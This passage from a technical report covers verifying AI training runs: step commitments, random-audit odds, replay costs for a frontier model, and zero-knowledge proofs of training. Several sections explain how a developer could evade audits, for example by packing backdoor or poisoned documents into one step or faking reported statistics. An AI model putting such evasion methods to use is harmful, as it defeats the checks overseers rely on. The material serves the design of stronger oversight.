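1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the settings, the starting weights, a Merkle root of the data, and the rule for choosing steps to check.
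2. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by publishing hashes that cover all the records and the final weights. The auditor confirms receipt and notes the time.
4. The auditor waits for the next output of a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers nobody can predict. It hashes that number together with the seal, and the result determines the sample.
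5. The provider hands over the records, checkpoints and minibatches that the auditor needs to replay the sampled steps. If anything is missing, the run fails.

The beacon matters because a draw that depended only on the seal would be easy to manipulate. The provider could keep changing a harmless entry, such as a salt, and recomputing the hashes until the sample missed every bad step, without any further training. Even with a beacon, the provider must not be able to submit several seals and choose the one with the most favorable sample. Xia and colleagues' prototype has no beacon and instead draws the sample using random numbers generated locally after sealing. That is enough for an auditor checking on its own behalf, but a publisher who relied on the result would have to trust that the draw was fair.

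If a protocol reveals the verifier's choices one epoch at a time, a developer could wait until the verifier's budget runs out and then deviate. Nguyen and colleagues, whose protocol works this way, suggest selecting each segment with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, so that past choices would give no hint about later ones.

Committing to every step adds little time to a run. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights, hashing and recording added less than 1 percent to the time per step. But the deterministic settings that exact replay requires added 13 to 50 percent, depending on text length.

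### The odds of catching a bad step

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the verifier draws s steps at random. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n. The verifier could draw C(N, s) different samples, all equally likely, and C(N − k, s) of them contain no bad step. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

If one of four steps is bad and the auditor samples two, three of the six possible samples include the bad step, so P, the probability of catching it, is one half. Xia and colleagues work out a more realistic case, in which the auditor samples ten of 200 steps. The auditor then catches a run with one bad step 5.0 percent of the time, a run with five 22.8 percent of the time, and a run with ten 40.9 percent of the time.

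In a long run, P is very close to 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the share of steps checked. The length of the run drops out, leaving only that share and the number of bad steps. For a run of a million steps, the formula gives these odds:

| Bad steps | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 91.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

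These odds apply to a single attempt. Liu and Sharma, who check 1 percent of updates, register one attempt per run and count an abandoned run as a failure. The audit depends on this rule against retries. By the formula, a run with 250 bad steps passes about 8 percent of the time, so without the rule a developer would succeed after twelve runs on average. A run with one bad step passes at the first attempt 99 percent of the time. Both cases take far fewer runs than the 100 or so complete training runs that Liu and Sharma say a cheater would need even if retries were allowed.

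A developer who skips steps to save money has to skip many to save a worthwhile amount, and random checks catch that easily. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may need to alter far fewer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew. An attacker therefore does not have to corrupt more steps when a model is trained on more data. If 250 documents were enough and each fell in a different step, an audit of 1 percent of steps would catch the attack 92 percent of the time. If the attacker put all 250 into one minibatch, and the model still learned the backdoor from that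 single update, the audit would catch it 1 percent of the time.

The publisher's 5,000 documents in the earlier example come to five million tokens, and OPEN-1B processed about 4.9 million tokens per step. A developer training at that scale could also hide all of them in two steps, though the model might learn less from them than if they were spread through the run.

### Correct steps after a bad one

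An auditor can catch a single dishonest step only by replaying that step, even though every later state depends on it. In the earlier example with one weight, an honest step moved the weight from 0.50 to 0.47. Suppose the developer secretly adds a forbidden document at step 7, which moves the weight to 0.45 instead, and then trains honestly. An auditor who checks step 8 loads the recorded 0.45, applies the declared minibatch and gets exactly the recorded result. Every later step matches too, so only the replay of step 7 fails.

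Xia and colleagues therefore warn against counting the later steps as further chances to catch the cheat. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the same point in its definitions, which count a stage of training as honest if the developer computed it correctly from the state before it, even if that state was false.

Widely spaced checkpoints give the auditor a few more chances to catch a deviation. Suppose a run has a checkpoint every five steps and deviates at step 7. An auditor who draws step 8, 9 or 10 has to start from the state after step 5, and so replays step 7 as well. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, drawing step 11 also exposes the deviation, because the auditor replays the previous segment to confirm the loss reported at step 10. Counting step 7 itself, five possible draws catch the one bad step, but the auditor does more work for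 each draw.

When the verifier draws whole segments, the formula applies to segments instead of steps, and the location of the bad steps matters. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the million-step run has 10,000 segments. If the verifier replays 100 of them and 250 bad steps are scattered at random, it still catches the run about 92 percent of the time. If the developer packs the bad steps into three segments, the odds fall to 3 percent.

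Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on runs in which the developer had never computed part of the training. They replayed ten segments from each run, for three kinds of small network with at most 500,000 weights:

| Share of the run never computed | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent figure came from a network for which the random draws, by chance, missed the invented segments unusually often. The verifier would need to check 29 segments instead of ten to catch 95 percent of the runs in the first row. If the developer tampered with only one segment, ten draws would catch it 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the length of the run. Including the verifier's own training run, the procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network.

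### Checking steps while the run is in progress

A verifier who samples single steps takes away the advantage of packing bad steps together, but it needs the state just before each one. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it would have to replay about fifty steps on average to reach the one it wanted. Liu and Sharma avoid this by checking updates during training, while the state is still in the computer's memory. A monitoring program on the developer's own machine handles each update as follows:

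1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the minibatch.
2. The training program computes the update, and the monitor records fingerprints of the result.
3. The monitor hashes these records together with secret material, and the hash determines whether to check the update. In the experiments it checked 1 percent.
4. If the hash selects the update, the monitor has it recomputed from the earlier state and compares the results.

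The developer commits to a result before the updates to be checked are chosen, so it cannot limit its cheating to updates it knows will go unchecked. To keep the fingerprints small, the monitor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes the product. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always changes the fingerprint.

The monitor also hashes every short sequence of consecutive tokens in the training data. This helps the publisher more than the Merkle tree of whole files described earlier, where changing one comma was enough to hide a document. With the sequence hashes, changing a comma alters only the hashes of the sequences that contain it, so the rest of the document would still match, but a paraphrase would not match.

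Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to two billion weights. The slowdown of at most 19 percent mentioned earlier applies to a two-billion-weight model split across two GPUs, a setting that suits the system well because it can copy data while the GPUs communicate. With 1 percent of updates checked, the system almost always detected text that had been added, removed or substituted in the quantities earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly through the run. By the formula, a developer who confined it to one update would escape detection 99 percent of the time.

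Under this arrangement, an outside verifier checks the signatures, the hashes and the recorded outcomes of the checks without replaying any training itself. In the fast version, the signatures come from the obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled to hide its signing keys. A developer who extracted those keys could sign an invented run. Liu and Sharma also describe a stricter but slower version that relies on a cryptographic proof of what the program did. Xia and colleagues' auditor replays the steps itself and needs no such program, but it must have matching hardware and software, and it sees the model and the sampled data.

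### Signals that might guide the sample

Purely random sampling ignores signs of trouble in the record. In proof-of-learning, the verifier checked the largest updates, which let a forger control which steps were checked. Xia and colleagues combine such signs with random sampling. They rank all steps by how unusual the reported loss change and update size are. With ten draws, eight come from the top 15 percent of the ranking and two from the remaining steps.

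For a 200-step run with five bad steps, the odds of drawing at least one of them depend heavily on the ranking:

| Bad steps ranked in the top 15% | Odds of drawing one |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 30.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 64.0% |
| Ranking ignored, all draws random | 22.8% |

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with five bad steps in each of six runs. In three of the runs, the bad steps used four times the declared learning rate, and the ranking put three of the five near the top in each run. In the other three, the provider skipped the updates, and the ranking caught only one of the fifteen.

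They then timed audits on a smaller model, using enough draws for a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one bad step. When five steps had the wrong learning rate, the ranking reduced the draws from 37 to 12 and the median time by 49 percent. With ten such steps, it reduced the draws from 20 to 6 and the time by 67 percent. When five updates were skipped, it raised the draws from 37 to 46 and the time by 38 percent.

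Those savings are hard to rely on. Xia and colleagues set the number of draws using their knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor lacks, and the timings come from a single honest run of 100 steps. The provider also writes the reports that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the values reported for the bad steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps ranked near the top, and the auditor needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for purely random sampling. Replay would expose the false values, but only at the steps the auditor drew.

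In another test, a random sample of ten steps from a 100-step run included a false report, and the auditor rejected the run when it reached that step. By then it had replayed 34 steps, including repeats, in 145 seconds, while the original training had taken 363 seconds. When a run is this short, sampling saves too little to justify the risk of missing a bad step. An approximate unlearning run may be equally short. If so, the verifier should replay all of it and use random sampling only for the original training or a full retraining.

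Statistics reported by the developer cannot replace replay. Nguyen and colleagues tested a forgery in which the forger stops training early and fills in the rest of the record with slightly altered genuine statistics from earlier in the run. None of the three detectors they tried ranked a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one in more than 56 percent of comparisons, and random guessing would do so in 50 percent.

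*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* had tried in 2023 to get evidence from the checkpoints themselves. It exploits the fact that a language model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just seen. The verifier computes a memorization score for each training example:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

For a GPT-2 model, the average score of a segment's text was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. If a developer skips some of the declared text, too many examples show no such rise, and their share gives an upper estimate of how much the developer skipped. In the experiments, this estimate could distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5 percent of its text. It also exposed fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones. The verifier needs about 1 percent of the examples, so testing every segment takes about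 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training.

These tests help confirm that a developer used the data it listed. The publisher worries instead that the developer used data it did not list, and a verifier cannot compute memorization scores for text it does not have. The publisher could supply its own documents for testing, but a model can score well on them after learning from quotations in other texts.

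### Auditing across different hardware

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with a tolerance, so auditors need not own the same GPUs as the developer. After the developer commits to its checkpoints, a committee of auditors replays randomly chosen segments. For each segment, the auditors compute the gradient on the same minibatch at both the weights they reached and the weights the developer recorded, then compare the two gradients number by number.

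Su and colleagues set limits on acceptable differences by replaying a short honest run on several kinds of GPU beforehand, measuring the size of the differences at many percentiles, and tripling those values. Limits at many percentiles are more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a manipulation that affects only a few numbers.

They tested the limits on 1,000 segments of each of four models after altering 200 of the segments, for example by dropping a tenth of the minibatch, reusing an old gradient or changing the input data. The check rejected all the altered segments and none of the honest ones. In a harder test, an attacker who knew the limits pushed the training as strongly as they allowed towards 100 chosen wrong answers. The attacker got a language model with four billion weights to give 86 of the wrong answers when nobody checked, 86 when the verifier used a memorization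 test, and none when the verifier used the gradient check.

The same experiment is further evidence against comparing weights by distance. With a distance tolerance, the attacker got none of the 100 wrong answers when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but got all 100 when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart and the tolerance was correspondingly looser.

Su and colleagues estimate that their audit would add 14.3 percent to the computation for a million-step run with 2,000 steps per segment. The estimate assumes that the developer trains only 25 million of the model's weights and that five auditors each replay 25 of the 500 segments. The attack success rate of zero applies only to the segments the auditors open. If one segment is bad, they have a 5 percent chance of opening it. The scheme also assumes that most auditors are honest, and it does not cover direct attacks on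 the optimizer's state.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues accept that an affordable audit will miss some cheating, and aim to make cheating unprofitable. In their setting, a developer earns a reward for training a model and might skip stages to save computation. Suppose the reward is worth twice the cost of training, the run has 1,000 stages, and the verifier replays ten at random. Skipping one stage saves 0.1 percent of the training cost but carries a 1 percent chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of 2 percent of the training cost. The expected loss is twenty times the saving, even though the developer would escape detection 99 percent of the time.

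Honest training is provably the most profitable choice under certain assumptions about rewards and competition. If a caught cheater only forfeits the reward, the number of stages to check grows with the logarithm of the number of stages in the run. If the cheater also pays a penalty comparable to the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough for a run of any length.

Verifiers need incentives too. If cheating is unprofitable, developers stop cheating and verifiers never find anything. A verifier can then save money by approving every run without checking it, and once verifiers do that, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma. To solve it, they have the developer plant flags, which are stages trained correctly but with one of two alternative random seeds. The developer commits in advance to where the flags are and which seed each one uses. Verifiers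 earn money for every flag they identify and lose money for wrong answers, so they have to replay the stages to make a profit. In the experiments, a fifth of the stages were flags.

The argument works because a cheat who saves more computation has to skip more stages and so runs a higher risk. A developer who keeps forbidden documents in the training data may save no computation at all. Su and colleagues' version of the calculation allows for this by including V, the private value of getting away with the deviation. Leaving aside the reward, any saved computation and the risk of false alarms, their condition for honesty to pay is

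p · L > (1 − p) · V

where p is the probability of detection and L is the penalty. Suppose that keeping the publisher's documents is worth $1 million to the developer. If they affect 250 scattered steps and the verifier checks 1 percent of the run, p is 0.92 and a penalty of about $88,000 is enough. If the developer packs them into one step, p is 0.01 and the penalty has to exceed $99 million. An authority that sets the penalty in advance would not know which of these cases it faced, and it would also have to estimate how much the documents are worth to the developer.

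## What replay would cost for a frontier model

The penalties above assume a verifier who can replay 1 percent of a run. For a frontier model, even that is a large computing job. This section uses Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, as its example because its training figures are public, though Meta released it in 2024 and newer models have long since overtaken it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, puts training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. In the largest configuration, each GPU sustained about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run would take 67 days on all 16,384 GPUs, or 26 million GPU-hours. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Most steps used 8 or 16 million tokens, so the run had about 1.15 million steps.

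### Keeping the checkpoints

The weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes computing benchmarks, puts the size of a checkpoint that can restart the run at 5.29 terabytes, most of which is the optimizer's state. A transcript with 1,000 checkpoints, one about every 1,150 steps, would need 0.8 petabytes for the weights alone or 5.3 petabytes for the full state. The full state would take up about 2 percent of the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta describes for the training cluster. The training data adds only about 62 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

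Saving these checkpoints would hardly slow the run, because developers of large models already save them to recover from hardware failures. Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. From that failure rate, MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 16,000 processors should save its state about 155 times a day. That is about 10,000 checkpoints over 67 days, so the developer would only have to keep one in ten. But it would have to keep those for years if removal requests can arrive that late.

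Storage grows quickly as checkpoints get closer together. Saving a full checkpoint every 100 steps, as in OPEN-1B, would take about 61 petabytes. Saving only the weights, but at every step, would take about 935 petabytes, nearly four times Meta's storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests keeping the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. Checking an older step would still require replaying training from a permanent checkpoint.

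### Replaying one percent

One percent of the run is 3.8 × 10²³ operations. A verifier with 1,024 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need

3.8 × 10²³ / (1,024 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 930,000 seconds

or about 11 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, this costs about $530,000. The calculation assumes that the verifier's GPUs work as efficiently as Meta's did, that loading and comparing checkpoints takes no time, and that the verifier replays whole segments. It also assumes that exact arithmetic costs nothing extra. With software as slow as OPEN-1B's, the same replay would take about two months.

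With 1,000 checkpoints, replaying 1 percent of the run covers ten segments, which gives a 1 percent chance of catching a developer who tampered with only one segment. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require replaying 95 percent of the run, which would take the same 1,024 GPUs 2.8 years.

A much smaller cluster would be slower and might not work at all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 67 of them could barely hold the full state and would have no room for the computation. MLCommons treats 512 processes as a reasonable minimum for training a model of this size. In its main configuration, Meta divided each copy of the model among 128 GPUs and ran 128 copies in parallel. A verifier with 1,024 GPUs would have room for eight copies, so it would process each minibatch in sixteen rounds and add up the gradients in the original order.

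### What determinism costs the developer

Making a training run verifiable adds overhead throughout the run, whether or not anyone audits it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured part of this overhead by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, with each GPU processing different text and storing a share of the weights. They chose a deterministic kernel for each operation instead of switching on PyTorch's general deterministic mode. Most of the slowdown came from computing attention gradients, and it grew with the length of the text.

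Larger models also need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs. These GPUs must add their partial results at every layer. In tests on GPUs within one machine, the fastest method did not always add in the same order when messages exceeded 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives lost 64 and 89 percent of the bandwidth.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
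| Slowdown from determinism, 2,048-token texts | 1.6% | Measured, 7B model |
| The same, 4,096-token texts | 3.9% | Measured, 7B model |
| The same, 8,192-token texts | 8.2% | Measured, 7B model |
| Bandwidth lost in tensor parallelism | 64–89% | Measured, communication only |
| Added training time from the 64% loss | 6–10% | Projected |
| Hashing intermediate results during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected; a test version took 1.6–3.3% |
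| Total for Llama 3.1 405B, without tensor parallelism | 2–10% | Projected |

The projected total is $2–10 million on an assumed training budget of $100 million. It is hard to apply to the real run because it leaves out tensor parallelism, the splitting of each layer among several GPUs, and Meta split every layer among eight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also suggest that the lost bandwidth would matter little in practice, since GPUs can communicate while they compute. Their example is a 100-megabyte message, which is below the size at which the loss appeared. One layer's output for a text of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the run, is 268 megabytes. A custom communication program might prevent the loss, but they have not built one.

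Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 50 percent, about thirty times the 1.6 percent in the table, on a model of similar size with texts of 2,048 tokens. They were fine-tuning on a different GPU with different software, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the slowdown depends on the choice of kernels. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites a loss of up to 37.9 percent of throughput for the attention gradient alone.

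Even the low slowdown figures, 1.6 to 8.2 percent, would add 0.4 to 2.2 million GPU-hours to a run of 26 million. An audit that replays 1 percent of the run would take less, about 0.26 million.

### Hardware faults in an honest run

At this scale, some steps may fail an exact replay even if nobody cheated. Chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies of large computing fleets that suggest a much higher rate, one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 260 to 2,600 faults in 26 million GPU-hours. If each fault spoiled a different step, an exact replay of 1 percent of the steps would find about 3 to 26 mismatches in an honest run.

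OPEN-1B used only about 32,000 GPU-hours, so by the same estimate its developers should have expected at most three faults. Its successful restarts are therefore weak evidence about runs hundreds of times larger.

A verifier that rejects a run after any mismatch could thus reject an honest developer's run, but excusing mismatches would let a dishonest developer blame undeclared changes on random faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing the two cases as an open problem. Narrowing the mismatch to a single operation, as in *Verde*, might help, because a random fault should leave correct inputs and one wrong output, whereas an undeclared document would change the inputs from the start of the step.

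### Experts, generated data and several sites

The arithmetic so far covers dense pretraining, in which every weight is used to process every token and the developer has the data in advance. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router network sends each token to a few of many specialized blocks. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for any one token. Processing a token therefore takes about a thirteenth of the computation that Llama 3.1 405B needs, but a full checkpoint is about three times as large. MLCommons gives a checkpoint size of 15 terabytes for a trillion weights, and slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18.

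Routing also makes small errors more serious. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert in the replay, which then processes that token with different weights. An exact replay avoids this if the developer also fixes a rule for ties. A verifier who allows a tolerance would have to decide whether a changed route was an accident.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Much of the training data is therefore created during the run, so the developer cannot commit to all of it beforehand. This rules out the defense of deriving the random seed from the complete dataset. A verifier could accept the saved answers as ordinary data and replay only the weight updates, but it would have no evidence that the model generated them. To check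 that, it has to regenerate them from the recorded weights and seeds. If another trained model did the grading, that model needs a transcript too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can grade the answers.

When training spans several data centers, the run also has to sum gradients across sites in a recorded order. If different organizations operate the sites, each has to keep its part of the transcript and agree to produce it.

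### A cheaper check of matrix products

Nearly all the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product can take far less work than repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm, named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, does this with a random list of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that C is the product of A and B:

1. The verifier draws a random vector r.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result, which gives A(Br).
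3. It multiplies C by r and compares Cr with A(Br).

If C is correct, the two results agree. Take a small case:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), and both A(Br) and Cr are (41, 93). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (41, 94) and the check would fail. A forger who knew r could change the first row to 18 and 23, which still add up to 41, so the verifier must draw r after the developer has committed to C. In exact arithmetic with p possible values for each entry of r, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

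Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the standard way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B's layers, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

Rounding makes this check unreliable for ordinary training. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and multiplies 1.4 by 1.3. The exact product is 1.82, which it rounds to 1.8. With r = 3, the verifier computes 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 and then 1.4 × 3.9 = 5.46, which rounds to 5.5. Multiplying the reported 1.8 by 3 gives 5.4, so the results differ even though the developer did nothing wrong. A tolerance would again allow small false changes.

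The verifier could instead convert every number to an exact integer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, inside their proof system, the long integers this requires would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the verifier would also have to check that the GPU had rounded correctly at each stage of the sum. How to combine the two checks is an open question.

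Training with integers would avoid the problem. OPEN-1B used 8-bit integers for most of its multiplication, so the check should work for those products. Xia and colleagues tested the check on integer products across CPUs and GPUs, but found that some numbers in a language model grew too large for their integer format.

The verifier also needs A, B and C, but many of these matrices exist only briefly during a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing six intermediate results per layer. For one step of 16 million tokens, those results alone would take up about 270 terabytes. The developer would have to recompute them on request, so the check would reduce the verifier's work far more than the developer's.

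### Finding a cluster and protecting the secrets

A publisher or a data-protection authority is unlikely to own a thousand H100s. It could rent them or use the developer's original cluster, which would replay 1 percent of the run in about 16 hours. If it used that cluster, however, the developer would be supplying the machines used to check its own record.

Without a library such as RepOps, the verifier also needs the developer's type of GPU and its software. Veit cites a comparison in which researchers ran almost 88,000 small variations of existing models on five makers' chips. The outputs disagreed with those from an Nvidia H200 for 0.2 percent of the models on an AMD chip, 5.1 percent on a Huawei chip and 14.1 percent on an Apple chip.

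Replay also exposes the model weights and training data, which the developer most wants to protect. Replaying ten segments requires ten full checkpoints, about 53 terabytes in all, and a checkpoint from late in the run is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The verifier would also receive about 1 percent of the training data, which may include personal information or text that the developer licensed under confidentiality terms.

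*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later it brings the data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster, where a program compares them with the hashes, replays segments and reports whether they passed. The same cluster could search the declared data for the publisher's documents and release only the answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a similar "mutually verified data center" for agreements between countries.

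Both sides would have to inspect the chips and software and agree on which results may leave the building. The Chinchilla paper says that keeping such clusters compatible with developers' hardware "may prove quite challenging". It also predicts that the costs of storage and replay will grow in proportion to the computing power developers use, and says developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

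### Short unlearning runs

Approximate unlearning takes far less computation. Suppose a developer wants to remove the publisher's five million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B. It makes ten passes through them, each time adding an equal amount of other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. That is 100 million tokens, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. With the same assumptions as before, the costs compare as follows:

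| Replay | GPU-hours | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining | 26 million | 2.9 years | $53 million |
| 1% of pretraining | 264,000 | 11 days | $530,000 |
| All of the unlearning run | 170 | 10 minutes | $340 |

Loading the model and preparing the software would probably take longer than the replay. Even if exact arithmetic made the run seven times slower, it would finish in little more than an hour. The verifier could therefore replay every step instead of sampling. The transcript needs only a full checkpoint from the start of the run and a hash of the final state.

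Experiments on smaller models support this. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights in 300-step runs, training only a small set of added weights. They replayed seven such runs, and all 2,100 steps matched bit for bit. At about 3.5 seconds per step, a run on the 7-billion-weight model takes around 17 minutes on one GPU.

Exact unlearning by full retraining would take the developer another 26 million GPU-hours. A verifier who wanted to check 1 percent of the new run would again need 1,024 GPUs for 11 days.

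## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and unlearning

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that training followed the agreed rules without revealing the checkpoints and training data that replay would expose. The proof is a short file that the verifier checks against the published commitments. The verifier needs no GPUs, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training did.

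### Turning a step into equations

The developer first writes the training step as equations that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w · x from an input x, and let the loss be half the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer y. One step then comes to four equations:

p = w · x

e = p − y

g = e · x

w′ = w − η · g

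Here p is the prediction, e the error, g the gradient and w′ the new weight. If w = 0.50, x = 2, y = 0.85 and η = 0.1, then p = 1, e = 0.15, g = 0.30 and w′ = 0.47, as in the earlier one-weight example. If a developer had committed to the same data and starting weight but claimed a new weight of 0.48, no values of p, e and g would satisfy all four equations. Cryptographers call each equation a constraint and the secret values the witness.

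Proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers below a large prime, where counting wraps around to 0 at the prime. The developer therefore has to represent fractions as whole numbers. In hundredths, w = 0.5 becomes 50 and x = 2 becomes 200. Their product, 10,000, is in ten-thousandths, so the developer divides it by 100 to return to hundredths. When the division leaves a remainder, extra constraints check the rounding.

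Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual solution, a lookup argument. The developer and the verifier agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

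Every entry in a matrix product is a long sum, so proving the product mostly means proving sums. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. For example, a developer might commit to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claim that they add up to 10. The formula f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b produces these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

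1. The developer adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4a. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5, which gives 23.
3. The developer sends f(5, b) = 11 + b. The verifier tries b = 0 and b = 1, gets 11 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 7, which gives 18. It then has the developer open the commitment at f(5, 7), which is also 18.

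A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 3 + 5a. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false and true formulas give different values at almost any random a. At a = 5 the false formula gives 28 instead of 23, and the developer needs another false formula to support 28. The error almost always survives until the last round, where it conflicts with the commitment. A sum of a million terms takes about twenty rounds. In practice, the developer derives the random values by hashing its own messages, so the whole exchange becomes a single file.

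### What "succinct" and "zero-knowledge" add

A proof is succinct if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the witness except that the statement is true. Succinctness would let the publisher check a long training run on a laptop, and zero knowledge would let the developer withhold the weights and data.

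A proof can be succinct without hiding the data, and vice versa. The sumcheck above is succinct but reveals values of f, so Liao and colleagues combine it with commitments that hide them. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, mostly used a proof system that hides the data but is slow to check. For a small model, the developer took about four and a half minutes to prove training, and the verifier took a minute and a half to check the proof. A succinct version cut checking to one second but raised proving time to 34 minutes, and it also needed a one-time preparation of about eight minutes.

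### Chaining the steps

Each step's proof includes commitments to the state before and after the step. The verifier checks that the second commitment in one proof equals the first commitment in the next. To avoid sending a million proofs, the developer can combine them into one by repeatedly proving that the newest step is correct and that the developer has a valid proof for all the earlier steps.

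If the proofs cover every step, the verifier no longer depends on a random audit happening to catch a bad one. Even one bad step in a million, such as one containing all the forbidden documents, makes it practically impossible for the developer to produce a certificate that passes verification.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Garg and colleagues with formulating the zero-knowledge proof of training, and names the 2024 system Kaizen as an attempt to combine proofs of many steps more efficiently. Both worked on models that are small by today's standards. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early protocols were largely limited to models such as logistic regression, and that Kaizen took about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run described earlier would take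 more than two years.

### The cost of proving a language model's training

Liao and colleagues extended proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion weights. Their system, later renamed VeriLoRA, produces proofs for fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The proofs cover the model's predictions, the gradients and the update.

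Xia and colleagues report that their system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving a 300-step fine-tuning run would take 10 to 21 hours, while exact replay of a 300-step run on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 17 minutes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and combines the proofs into one certificate.

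Much of the slowdown comes from the arithmetic. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while GPUs get most of their speed from circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

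LoRA is also a weak basis for unlearning. It adds matrices but leaves the original weights, which were trained on the publisher's documents, unchanged, so anyone who has the separate files can discard the matrices and recover the old model.

### Why most proofs cover a fixed-point version

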